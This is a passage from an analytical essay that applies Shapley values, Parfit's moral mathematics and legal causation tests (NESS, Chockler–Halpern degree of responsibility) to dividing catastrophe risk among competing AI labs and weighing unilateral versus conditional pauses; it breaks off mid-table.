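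Ferey and Dehez's fairness test fails for the same reason. They call a division unobjectionable if every group of wrongdoers pays at least the damage it would have caused alone and at most the damage it added to what the others caused. The court's division in *Webb* passes. For the three labs, A would have to bear at least 24 points and at most 3, so no division can pass. A's Shapley share of 12 is a compromise between the two figures, and someone who thinks either figure is right has no particular reason to accept it.

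Shapley shares can be unequal when contributions overlap. Ferey and Dehez consider three firms that poison a salmon pond, where 75 units of chemicals are enough to kill the fish. Firm 1 pours in 50 units and firms 2 and 3 pour in 30 each. The fish would have survived without firm 1, but would still have died if only firm 2 or only firm 3 had been absent, so under the "but for" test firm 1 pays for everything. A division by quantity would charge firm 1 about 45% and the others about 27% each. The Shapley shares are two-thirds for firm 1 and a sixth for each of the others. They take account of the threshold, which a division by quantity ignores, and they still charge firms 2 and 3, which would pay nothing under the "but for" test.

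### Whose conduct is taken as given

The most serious weakness of Shapley accounting is that its result depends on which actors are counted, meaning included in the division of risk. C's defenders may say that A and B will race whatever C does, so their conduct is part of the background. C is then the only counted actor, and the only possible order has C entering a world that already contains A and B. C's share is 27 − 30, or −3, which is its marginal contribution. Marginal accounting is always Shapley accounting with a single counted actor.

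Counting more actors changes C's share repeatedly, although nothing about C or the danger changes.

| Counted actors | A | B | C | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | – | – | −3 | – |
| A and C | 4.5 | – | −1.5 | – |
| A, B and C | 12 | 12 | 3 | – |
| A, B, C and a chip maker | 4.25 | 4.25 | 0.25 | 18.25 |
| A, B, C, a chip maker and a government | 2.3 | 2.3 | −0.2 | 11.3 each |

The last two rows assume that no lab could develop advanced AI without this chip maker and that the government could have stopped every lab.

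So people who agree on every figure in the risk table can still disagree about whether C's share is positive. Someone who counts only C measures how C's entry changes the risk when A and B are racing. Someone who counts all three also holds A and B responsible for their own decisions. Neither approach is a mistake, but a defender of C who uses the first must let A use it too, and A can then take B and C as given and report a share of only 3 points.

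Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, use Shapley shares to divide responsibility among people who make choices in turn, and show that the shares can depend heavily on how each person is assumed to react to the others. In one example, three people injured in a car accident each need a helper, and four bystanders arrive one after another. Bystander 1 helps and the rest do not, so two people go without help. If bystanders 2, 3 and 4 would have refused whatever happened, each bears a third of the responsibility. If bystander 4 would have helped on seeing bystander 3 help, bystander 3 bears two-thirds and the other two bear a sixth each, because bystander 4 would have followed bystander 3's example and all three injured people would have had a helper.

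Another of their examples is closer to a race. A prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a gun that is already loaded. Guard 1 loads, guard 2 holds back, and guard 3 fires. If guard 3 would have fired anyway, guard 3 bears all the responsibility. If guard 3 fired only because guard 1 had loaded the gun, guards 1 and 3 bear half each. A lab that releases a model too early because a rival is about to release one is in guard 3's position. Whether the rival shares the responsibility depends on whether the lab would otherwise have waited, which outsiders can rarely establish.

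Baier and colleagues also separate responsibility before an event from responsibility after it. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that exactly one of them has a live bullet but not which one. Beforehand, each has a tenth of the responsibility. Afterwards, if the question is who caused the death, the marksman with the live bullet has all of it. Similarly, a levy would divide a risk that all the labs pose, but if investigators later traced a disaster to A's model, A might have all the causal responsibility. The survey *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) notes that forward-looking measures suit the design of a system and backward-looking ones the investigation of a failure.

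Baier and colleagues warn that their shares measure one participant against the others in the same model and should not be compared across models. By that standard, it would be wrong to say that C became more responsible when its share rose from −1.5 to 3 between versions of the case.

### Governments, chip makers, investors and foreign labs

A few companies supply nearly all the advanced chips, so there is a strong case for including a chip maker in the calculation. In the table, an indispensable supplier is assigned two-thirds of the risk, because it adds nothing when it enters before the labs and nearly everything when it enters after them. That seems excessive for a company that only sells hardware, and the weighted shares in *Webb* exist partly to correct such results. But the supplier's large share helps explain why many proposals for controlling AI start with chips.

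It isn't clear what it would mean for a government to be absent. Ferey and Dehez suggest an answer by defining v(S) as the harm that would have occurred if everyone outside S had behaved lawfully. The world "without" a government is then one in which it regulates AI properly, and its share measures the harm added by its failure to do so. Similarly, the world without lab C could be one in which C takes every reasonable precaution. If C already does, its share is zero, and the dispute would be about which precautions are reasonable. Critics who think no one can develop advanced AI responsibly at present would say the only reasonable precaution is not to build it.

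Investors are easier to replace. Suppose two investors back the labs and either could have funded all of them. Removing one investor would not change the risk, because the other would still fund the labs. But counting both alongside the labs would give each investor a Shapley share of about 7 of the 27 points and shrink the labs' shares accordingly. Anyone who wants to hold the labs responsible for most of the risk therefore has a reason to leave investors out, as does anyone who wants to protect investors.

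Foreign labs can also be treated as part of the surroundings, but then the first row of the risk table is no longer zero. If labs in other countries would create a 15% chance of catastrophe without A, B and C, the three have only 12 percentage points to divide. If the foreign labs are included in the division instead, all 27 points are shared out, but no domestic regulator can charge those labs. A levy would therefore leave their shares uncollected, like the shares of the insolvent employers in *Barker*.

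Companies could also try to lower their shares by changing who counts as a separate company. If A and B merged and the risk table otherwise stayed the same, their combined share would fall from 24 points to 22.5, and C's would rise from 3 to 4.5. This 1.5-point reduction is smaller than the 4.5 points under equal shares, but a merger that changes nobody's behaviour should arguably have no effect.

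### The rows that nobody can observe

People who agree on which actors to count still need to fill in the rest of the risk table. The largest part of C's share comes from the row in which only C develops AI. If C alone created a 3% risk instead of 12%, and the other rows stayed the same, its share would be zero. If C alone were as dangerous as A alone, its share would be 7 points.

It is hard to say what that world would be like. In a world with Anthropic and no OpenAI, for example, Anthropic would need different founders with different reasons for starting it. A lone safety-focused lab might move more slowly because it had no competitors. It might also be less careful than it is now, if it had built its reputation on being safer than its competitors. The 12% in the three-lab example is therefore a guess, because it describes a company that would probably not exist in that world.

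Shapley accounting is less sensitive, however, to the assumption that C makes A and B race less. If C sped them up instead, and the total were 33% rather than 27%, C's marginal contribution would change from −3 to 3 points, but its Shapley share would change only from 3 to 5. The method may appeal to people who distrust claims about how rivals respond, though it replaces one uncertain figure with several others.

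The number of rows is also a problem. Twenty counted actors have more than a million possible groups, and thirty have more than a billion. Baier and colleagues show that in their models a computer can quickly check whether a particular group is responsible, but that calculating the shares belongs to a class of counting problems with no known fast general method. Software can approximate the shares by averaging over a random sample of orders. That helps when a program can calculate each row, but for labs a panel of experts would have to estimate each one. Experts who found it hard to agree on the actual risk of a catastrophe would not do better at estimating the risk in a million hypothetical cases.

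Shapley shares are sometimes simple to compute. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used them to explain how AI changes the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack. They divided the change among four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed, and the damage it does. The expected loss is the product of the four. Multiplying becomes adding on a logarithmic scale, so each factor adds the same amount in every order and there is nothing to average. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, for example, the number of attackers would account for a third of the increase and the chance of success for two-thirds.

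At AI's October 2025 capability level, no factor was consistently the main one, and the frequency of attacks was never the largest. Some shares were negative. In the espionage scenario, which involved the most capable state hackers, all four factors fell, implying that AI made these attackers less effective. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to using language models instead of human experts for most of the estimates. The models estimated that AI tools would hinder expert hackers, and their ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the averages. The negative shares may therefore be poor evidence about real attacks, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

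Their study is among the few that apply Shapley shares to risks from AI, and it divides the risk among factors rather than developers. It can indicate whether defenders should worry more about the number of attacks or their quality, but not how much of the increase is due to OpenAI or Anthropic. That would require knowing what attackers could do without some companies' models. The simple arithmetic would also no longer apply, because a hacker who already has one good model gains much less from a second, so the order in which the models arrived would matter.

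### Weitze: a range instead of a number

*Causal Attribution Bounds* (Weitze, 2025) argues that Shapley shares are one defensible choice among many, even though only one rule meets Shapley's conditions. Weitze considers two causes in sequence, where the earlier one may affect whether the later one happens. Some of the total effect clearly belongs to one cause, because that cause would have produced it alone. The rest is joint, and each cause has a reasonable claim to it. Weitze accepts any division that gives each cause its own effect and splits each joint effect in any proportion, including giving all of it to one cause. Shapley shares split the joint effects equally because Shapley's conditions require it, although the facts are also consistent with other splits.

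A cause's Shapley share also depends on whether the analyst holds the other causes fixed when one is removed or lets them respond. Suppose A and C are the only labs, and C exists only because A does, much as Anthropic exists partly because OpenAI did. A alone would create a 24% risk, C alone would create 12%, and together they create 24%. If C stays in place when A is removed, the Shapley shares are 18 points for A and 6 for C. If C disappears along with A, they are 24 and 0. Both are valid averages over the two orders of entry, but only the second holds A responsible for C's existence.

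Weitze recommends reporting the lowest and highest shares that any acceptable division gives. For C in this two-lab case, they are −12 and 12 points, so both its defenders and its critics could find support in the range. C would have the highest share if it bore all the extra risk that its own models bring and A took all the credit for the overlap between the two labs. C would have the lowest share if both choices were reversed.

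The range can also be narrow. Weitze reanalysed an experiment in Jamaica that gave stunted toddlers a food supplement, psychological stimulation or both, and measured their earnings as adults. The two treatments hardly affected each other, so the highest and lowest shares for stimulation were almost identical. In a study of how news stories about immigration affect attitudes, by contrast, the choice of method determined whether the framing of the story had a statistically significant share, so a researcher could have picked the method that gave the conclusion they preferred.

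The three-lab example resembles the immigration study more than the Jamaican one, because overlap and racing make up so much of the risk. A company or critic who reports a single Shapley share for a lab is choosing how to split those joint effects, and should say why. Weitze would use attribution mainly to communicate how a system works. When a decision can be fully specified, Weitze advises working out the best choice directly, without dividing up credit first. That advice is less useful to a government designing a levy, which must charge each company a specific amount and cannot base the charge on a range from −12 to 12 points.

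## Whether a share tells a lab what to do

A lab might mistake its share of the risk for the amount of good it would do by stopping. In the three-lab example, A has a Shapley share of 12 points, but its absence would lower the risk by only 3, so A would overestimate the benefit of pausing by a factor of four. Marginal contributions avoid this mistake but lead to a different one when several labs rely on them at once. Philosophers and charity donors have worked through both problems using cases about saving lives and giving money, where the numbers are easier to agree on.

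### Parfit's rescue missions

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a hundred miners trapped in a shaft as floodwater rises. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save all the miners. Parfit tells the story in the first person, but this report calls the rescuer Ruth. Three others are ready to go. Ruth could join them, or she could save ten other people elsewhere by herself, in which case a fifth person would take her place on the platform.

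She should save the ten, because they will die if she joins the others, while the miners will live whatever she does. Yet she scores higher for joining on two of the three accountings.

| Way of counting | Ruth joins the mission | Ruth goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Average share, among the four on the platform | 25 | 10 |
| Shapley share, among the five possible rescuers | 20 | 10 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 10 |

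Parfit calls the averaging method the "Share-of-the-Total View" and lists it first among five mistakes in moral mathematics, but he also tries to repair it. Suppose all five go, so that each has a share of 20 lives. By joining, Ruth has cut the other four's shares from 25 to 20 each, a total of 20. She should subtract that total from her own share, which leaves her with nothing, the right answer.

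The first correction fails in the Second Rescue Mission. Only four people can reach the miners, all four are needed, and Ruth could instead save fifty others alone. Her share of the hundred miners is 25, so by that count she should leave, and a hundred people would die so that fifty could live. Parfit therefore adds a second correction, under which Ruth also counts the 75 she adds to the other three rescuers' shares (3 × 25), bringing her total to 100. Each of the four now counts as saving all hundred miners, so the shares no longer divide up the total, and Parfit drops them. On his view, the act that benefits people most is the one that leaves people best off, regardless of who else contributed. This is marginal accounting, and the mistake it corrects is still common enough that a newsletter post, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), restates the argument for a new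 audience.

Unlike the average share, the Shapley share of 20 can be defended on the ground that it came from an incomplete table. That table covered only the miners and left out the ten people Ruth could save. A complete table gives the most that each group could achieve.

| Group | Most lives it could save |
|---|---|
| Up to three of the others | 0 |
| All four others | 100 |
| Ruth, alone or with one or two others | 10 |
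| Ruth and three others | 100 |
| All five | 110 |

Ruth adds 10 lives if she enters first, second, third or last, and 100 if she enters fourth, for an average of 28. The five can save the 110 in the last row only if she saves the ten while the others save the miners, so that is the best plan. If she helped save the miners instead, the five would save only 100 and her share would be 26. The same method works for the Second Rescue Mission, where her share is 62.5 if she joins and 50 if she leaves.

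The repair works, but the shares contribute very little to it. Ruth's two shares differ by 2 in the first case, a fifth of the ten lives at stake, and by 12.5 in the second, a quarter of the fifty. Her actual choice affects only the last row of the table, which has a weight of one in five, or one in four, in her share. So when she picks the larger share from a complete table, she is picking the larger total, divided by the number of people. She has to know both totals before she can work out the shares, so she could choose by comparing the totals directly.

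### Two donors and three projects

Marginal reasoning gives Ruth the right answer because the others' plans are settled. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives an example where they aren't settled. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each to give away. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each.

If both donors fund P, the total is 15, and each has a marginal impact of 15 because P fails without either of them. If one funds Q and the other funds R, the total is 20, but each has a marginal impact of only 10. Sempere concludes that donors who each want the largest marginal impact will choose P and leave the world 5 units worse off. Shapley shares favor Q and R instead, because each donor gets 10 for funding one of them and 7.5 for funding P. In a larger version, twenty people can either join one project worth 100 that needs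 all of them or each run a separate project worth 10. Each person has a marginal impact of 100 on the joint project, but the separate projects are worth 200 in total.

Sempere then claims more generally that if everyone maximizes their Shapley share per dollar, the total will be as large as possible. In the informal proof, each dollar counts as a separate agent, and money goes first to the projects with the highest share per dollar.

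That proof leaves out how the money gets there. Alice can choose only where her own $1,000 goes, not between two joint plans, and the total also depends on Bob.

| | Bob funds P | Bob funds R |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds P | 15 | 10 |
| Alice funds Q | 10 | 20 |

If Alice expects Bob to fund P, she should fund it too, because the total is then 15 rather than 10. If she expects him to fund R, she should fund Q. Marginal reasoning therefore doesn't lead the donors into the worse plan, but neither it nor Shapley shares will get them out of it. When both fund P, Alice's share is 7.5. If she alone moves to Q, the total drops to 10 and her share to 5. Her share reaches 10 only if Bob also moves to R.

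Parfit had already discussed problems of this form, in which two people can each do the best thing open to them and still miss the best result. *Reasons and Persons* also asks whether a person belongs to a group that could have done better by acting together, and whether the person could have persuaded the group to do it. If so, that is what the person ought to have done, which means Alice should ring Bob.

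Another objection is that Shapley shares can mislead someone who acts after others have. Suppose Bob has already sent $1,000 to P. If Alice still compares 7.5 with 10, she funds Q, and the world gets 10 units instead of 15. In the discussion under a later post, *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, Manheim (2023) accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's rule that Shapley shares apply only while the others' decisions are still "live". Once Bob has paid, the rule counts only Alice, so her Shapley share equals her marginal contribution. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, concludes that Shapley shares never mislead people who count the right actors. Toby Crisford replies that marginal reasoning never misleads people who correctly predict what others will do. Crisford has a point, because working out whose decisions are still live takes the same knowledge as predicting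 what they will do.

The rule also rewards whoever commits first. If Bob likes P for family reasons and knows that Alice treats past payments as fixed, he can pay early and count on her to follow, at a cost of 5 units. Similarly, a lab could gain by convincing its rivals that it will race whatever they do, since they would then plan around it and stop trying to dissuade it.

### Three vaccines

Manheim examines what happens when people with a common goal all reason at the margin. In December 2020, Western regulators approved three Covid vaccines, from AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna. Each looks nearly worthless at the margin, because the other two would have been available without it. Manheim imagines three teams, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that a given team is the only one to succeed is 12.5%, so the three marginal values add up to 37.5% of a vaccine's value,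 even though the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If every funder refuses to pay more than the marginal value, a vaccine worth far more than it costs might get no funding.

Crisford objects that the 12.5% figure is right only if the other two teams are certain to try. If they are hesitating for the same reason, a team that goes ahead is much more valuable than that. But each team can then hope that another will take on the burden, which Crisford compares to a game of chicken.

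Shapley shares don't settle who should go ahead either, as Crisford shows with an example. Success is worth 8, and each attempt costs 2 and has an even chance of succeeding. The expected gain is 4 − 2 = 2 with one team trying, 6 − 4 = 2 with two, and 7 − 6 = 1 with three. The best number of teams is one or two, but with three, each has a positive share of 1/3 and might reasonably go ahead. The third team adds 1 in expected value and costs 2, so it should stay out. Grilo answers that a positive share shows only that trying is better than doing nothing, and that each team should compare it with other uses of its money. Crisford suggests more simply that three teams with the same goal can talk to each other and agree on who tries.

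Manheim worries most about funders. A donor who counts only marginal impact wants to leave anything that others might fund to them. Manheim's example is GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which discounts its own grants when it expects large health funders to give less as a result. Two organisations that both want fewer malaria deaths then each have a reason to wait for the other to pay. Labs are in a similar position with the safety research they publish, because every lab can use the results and each would rather a rival paid for them.

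In the same discussion, the commenter MichaelStJules argues that Shapley shares can't solve this problem. Everyone's shares add up to the total, so people who want the largest total can aim for it directly, while people who maximize only their own share may do redundant work for the credit. Manheim concedes that the shares are "the wrong tool" but maintains that the problem remains. Manheim replies that advising people to predict others better amounts to telling them to get the correct answer, and leaves open how to get people to cooperate.

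### Pausing alone and pausing together

Both lessons apply to labs. Suppose A can afford either to pause or to spend the same money on published safety research that would cut the total risk by 8 points. The figures in the three-lab risk table are a rough guide to what a pause would do today.

| What A does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Carries on as now | 27% |
| Pauses alone | 24% |
| Carries on and publishes the research | 19% |
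| Pauses together with B | 12% |
| Pauses together with B and C | 0% |

A's equal share is 9 percentage points and its Shapley share is 12. If A thinks a pause would reduce the risk by either amount, it will pause and give up the research. The risk will then be 24%, when it could have been 19%. The case has the same structure as the First Rescue Mission, with labs in place of rescuers. B corresponds to the person who steps onto the platform in A's place.

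Now B offers to pause if A does. The joint pause would remove 15 percentage points of risk, and A's half of that is 7.5, less than the 8 the research would remove. If A counts only its half, it turns B down and the risk is 19% instead of 12%. This time A's situation is that of the Second Rescue Mission, and it should count the whole 15 because there is no joint pause without A.

A's share of the risk is the same in both cases, but the right choice is different because B will act differently. A's decision should depend on the difference between two rows of the table, and A's beliefs about B and C determine which two. If only one lab pauses, its rivals' speed may change. In Gan's model, one lab's drastic restraint slowed the others.

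A conditional promise to pause is a step between pausing alone and signing a treaty. Parfit describes a "joint conditional agreement" in which each person promises to do their part if everyone else makes the same promise. Nobody gains by staying out in the hope that the rest will go ahead, because the agreement takes effect only if everyone joins. Parfit notes that the parties have to trust one another to keep the promise, and that in a large group somebody will probably refuse. Refusal should be less of a problem among the leading labs because there are few of them, but a single refusal can still leave most of the risk in place. If A and C pause without B, the risk falls only from 27% to 24%, while a pause by A and B without C lowers it to 12%.

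In the example, A loses nothing by offering such a promise, because A can still do the research if B refuses. A real lab has to worry that a rival will promise to stop and then carry on in secret, so the offer is much more useful if inspectors can check that both labs keep their word.

So far, the companies' actions have been closer to conditional restraint than to pausing alone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depend on mutual action and to some extent on government regulation. Jack Clark of Anthropic, in remarks that Quartz reported in June 2026, compared the situation to driving a car without a brake pedal. Since Anthropic can stop its own work, the missing pedal is one that would stop every lab.

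*Dario's "Pacing 2.0", a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and that it wants a law making every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The delay Anthropic accepts alone is therefore roughly a sixth to a quarter of the delay it would accept along with its competitors. This difference is equally consistent with Anthropic thinking that a delay does less good when only one company delays and with it not wanting to lose ground.

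Sometimes one lab acts first and another follows. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, including offices, badges and company laptops, without waiting for other labs. Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so this is only mild evidence that a rival would follow a lab that paused.

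### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Some people think a lab should go further and stop without any promise from its rivals. The labs are in similar positions and reason in similar ways, so if A concludes that it must race because the others will, B and C are probably reaching the same conclusion for the same reason. The likely outcomes are then that all of them race or all of them stop, so A should choose the policy it would want every lab like it to follow.

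The simplest case is two copies of one computer program playing against each other. Whatever one copy does, the other does too, so a program whose goal is a good result for both should cooperate. The copies don't communicate, and neither causes the other's move, so many decision theorists reject this inference. They argue that lab A's choice has no effect on lab B's, and that if the two labs really do think alike, A has only learned that B will race. Others hold that A should take the correlation into account even though it isn't a cause.

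Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, answers the argument without taking sides on that dispute. Carlsmith, a philosopher, was about to join Anthropic and so had a stake in the answer, though he also put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits. He grants that the race may resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better if all held back. But he argues that the stated beliefs and intentions of some current and potential developers suggest they would race even if everyone else had agreed to stop. Because these developers don't reason as Anthropic does, Anthropic can't in effect choose for them, and shutting down alone is not necessarily right. Carlsmith notes that some decision theories would have Anthropic follow the policy these developers would adopt if they had better views, but he finds this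 less natural as a first approach.

Carlsmith's reply shrinks the group a lab is choosing for, but doesn't always reduce it to one. Suppose B is the determined racer and A and C think alike, so that A is choosing for two labs. If both stop, the risk falls from 27% to 24%. If instead C is the determined racer and A and B think alike, the risk falls from 27% to 12% when both stop. The reply is therefore strongest when the determined racer could cause the catastrophe alone, as A and B each nearly could, and weaker when the only determined racers are far behind.

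It also rests on a claim about what rivals intend, and since November 2025 several of them have said something different. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes a January exchange in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing. He replied, "I think so." *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who in early September hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

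Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, saying that each lab has the incentive and the ability to train its models safely on its own, and he kept Meta out of the slowdown talks. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, also disagreed, saying that market forces were enough. Altman supports pacing but says it doesn't mean stopping. So if their chiefs mean what they say, Carlsmith's description no longer fits most of the leading American labs. It may still fit Meta, and nobody has shown that Chinese developers would stop.

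Rivals who sincerely say they would stop if others did may still not be like A in the way the argument from correlated choice requires. A could adopt a policy of stopping once the others have stopped, but if every lab did so, each would wait for the rest and the race would go on. A could instead promise publicly to stop if the others make the same promise. If every lab did that, they would all stop, so a lab that chooses for everyone who thinks as it does should choose the second policy. This is Parfit's conditional agreement again, and a lab can favour it without any unusual view about how to make decisions. The argument supports stopping first only if A believes its rivals are also about to stop first, and a rival's statement that it would follow is evidence against that.

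Suppose C carries on and A is unsure whether B would follow a pause. Let q be the chance that B stops if A does. A's pause then lowers the risk by 3 + 12q points. The pause is worth 3 points if q is zero and 6 if q is 25%, and it matches the 8 points from the research when q is about 42%. The arithmetic is the same whether B would stop because it had reasoned as A did or because it had watched A stop and felt free to follow. The philosophical dispute therefore matters less than it first appears, and the estimate of q matters more. Labs can raise q by making promises they would lose something by breaking, and by letting outsiders check whether they keep them.

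If a rival would race regardless, q is zero and no promise helps. For that case, Carlsmith proposes coordinated, enforced restraint, so that nobody builds superintelligence until people know much better how to do it safely. A US law could hold Meta to a speed limit whether or not Zuckerberg agreed with it, but it could not bind a laboratory in China, which is why Amodei's plan also includes agreements with authoritarian governments. He compares these to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers, under which neither side had to trust the other's reasoning.

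## Responsibility of a lab that could be replaced

Suppose a lab's rivals would race whatever it did, so that the chance of catastrophe would be just as high if the lab had never existed. Many people in its position would take this as an excuse: if we don't build it, someone else will. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The risk would be the same without us.
2. We are responsible only for what we change.
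3. So we are not responsible for the risk.

Real rivals might do only part of what an absent lab would have done, but I assume here that they would do all of it. The argument then depends on line 2, the difference premise. The premise has some merit. It implies the right choice for Ruth in the First Rescue Mission, since the miners would live whether or not she stood on the platform. It also implies that people are not responsible for disasters they had no power over.

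### Two people shoot at once

Parfit tests the difference premise with two people, X and Y, who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so he would still have died if only one of them had held fire. By that premise neither is responsible, although the man would be alive if both had held fire. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly.

He accepts that X did not harm the man, because X's shot left him no worse off. But he adds the principle that an act that harms no one can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

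Without some limit, this would include almost anybody. The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, though Astaire had nothing to do with the shooting. So Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is X and Y. If any one of three labs would be enough to cause a catastrophe, the group is all three labs, and none of them can excuse itself on the grounds that the other two would have caused it anyway.

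The limit can also excuse someone who was closely involved. In another of Parfit's cases, X has tricked a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves someone else's life in the only way he can, which also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. If X alone had acted differently, the man would have lived, because Y would not have killed him. The smallest group is therefore X alone, and Y did what he ought to have done.

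A lab that joined the race only because others had already made it dangerous might claim to be like Y. That is true only if the lab would stop if the others did. But suppose each of three labs would stop once the other two had. Any two of them could then have prevented the danger by stopping, so three pairs tie as the smallest group that could have prevented it, and the rule doesn't choose among them. Parfit met the same problem in a case where five people stand on a platform that needs only four, and he admitted that his principle needed a further claim.

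Parfit also claims that someone who believes enough others are already helping has no moral reason to join them. A lab might want a parallel principle for harm, that someone who believes enough others are already doing harm has no moral reason to stay out. Parfit doesn't offer that principle, under which neither shooter would have acted wrongly if each knew about the other.

### What each shooter knew

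Four years later, in the unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit took back the appeal to groups. He now thought he had confused two senses of "wrong". An act is objectively wrong if the person ought not to do it given all the facts, and subjectively wrong if they ought not to do it given what they had reason to believe at the time. The subjective sense is the one that matters for blame. Objectively, X and Y together acted wrongly, though neither did so individually. Whether to blame either one depends on the details.

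| What X and Y knew | Parfit's judgement |
|---|---|
| Neither knew the other was about to shoot | Each had reason to think his shot would kill, so each acted wrongly, and it would be just to punish both as murderers |
| They had agreed that both would shoot | Each acted wrongly in agreeing, because this made it likely that the other would shoot |
| They had no agreement, and each thought the other would probably shoot | Each should have held fire, which could do no harm and might have saved the man |
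| They had no agreement, and each was certain the other would shoot | It depends on why they shot. Wanting to shield each other from responsibility, for instance, may deserve blame |

The labs know about one another and have no pact to race, so the last two rows fit them best. A lab would find it hard to claim certainty that the others would continue, since several of the labs' leaders have said they would slow down if the others did. Suppose any one lab continuing is enough to create a 30% risk, and A thinks there is a 10% chance that B and C will both stop anyway. A's stopping will most likely achieve nothing, but it still reduces the risk by 3 percentage points on average. So even on Parfit's later view, which blames only individuals, A has a reason to stop.

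That reason can be outweighed. Parfit points out that holding back often has some downside if the others carry on, so each person has to predict what the others will do. If stopping would add 4 points to the risk unless B and C also stopped, perhaps because A's safety research would end, A should expect stopping to make things slightly worse (0.9 × 4 is more than 0.1 × 30). So the excuse works only for a lab that can show a real downside to stopping and has tried to estimate what its rivals will do.

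Parfit also denies that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide. The two murderers do not each deserve half the blame, so even a perfect division of the risk among labs would not settle how much to blame each one.

### Causes that make no difference

Parfit thought it didn't matter morally whether X's shot caused the death. Lawyers have to decide whether it did, and under the "but for" test neither shooter caused the death. Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, proposed a different test, usually called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Wright built on the work of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who had developed a nearly identical test, and of the philosopher J. L. Mackie.

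Under this test, an event was a cause if it belonged to a group of actual events that was enough to produce the harm, and the group would not have been enough without it. X's bullet was enough by itself, and so was Y's, so both shots were causes. Astaire's dancing was not a cause, because it was not a necessary part of any group that was enough to kill the man.

The test counts especially against the argument that someone else would have done it anyway, because the group can contain only things that happened. Suppose A builds a dangerous model that B would otherwise have built. B's model doesn't exist, so it can't be part of any group, and B's readiness to build it doesn't stop A's model from being a cause in the ordinary way.

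Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that nobody has defined "enough". In an example that Wright also discusses, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Drinking poisoned tea seems to be enough for a death, so the test counts Claire's poisoning as a cause, even though David plainly killed Pamela. Wright replies that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern agrees that this matters but doesn't see how it helps the test. Pamela dies whether or not she is alive when the poison takes effect, so drinking the tea still seems to be enough.

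In another of Halpern's examples, also adapted from Wright, one factory discharges 15 units of waste and another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to injure people. If the larger factory could only have discharged 15 units or none, the smaller one's waste is not a cause of the injuries, since 15 units are enough on their own. If the larger factory could have discharged any amount, the smaller one's waste is a cause, because its 13 units would have mattered if the other had discharged, say, 4. Whether a small lab is a cause of the danger can thus depend on whether a bigger rival could have trained a more modest model. Halpern thinks people should argue openly about such modelling choices, and prefers a definition that makes them explicit.

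The necessary-part test determines only whether someone was a cause. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees 2009) makes it one of three conditions for responsibility. The person must have chosen autonomously, their conduct must have been a cause by this test, and they must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. The paper responds to the claim that when many people contribute to a harm, responsibility sometimes belongs to the group and to none of its members. The philosopher Philip Pettit had warned that people could exploit such gaps by organizing themselves so that nobody is held responsible.

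In the version of the paper published in *Mind* in 2012, Braham and van Hees make the last condition precise with "avoidance potential", roughly the chance that a given choice would not have been a cause of the harm. This differs from the chance of preventing the harm. A replaceable lab can't prevent the catastrophe by stopping, but it can avoid being one of its causes, so it can meet the condition.

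The account assumes that people know which outcomes follow from which combinations of choices, and are unsure only about what others will choose. AI developers know much less. Opportunity is also easier to show for a company than for an engineer with a family to support and no other job offers.

### Three invented races

By the necessary-part test, every voter on the winning side of an election helped to cause the result, whether the vote was 11–0 or 6–5. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, thought that the voters in the landslide were less responsible, and defined a degree of responsibility to show it:

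degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this one person's choice would decide the outcome. In the 6–5 vote, any winning voter could change the result by switching, so k is 0 and each winning voter has degree 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch first, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. Someone who was not a cause has degree 0.

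Three hypothetical races each have three labs and a total risk of 30 percentage points. They differ only in how many labs it takes to create that risk.

| Labs it takes to create the risk | Marginal contribution of each | Shapley share of each | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0 | 10 | 1/3 |
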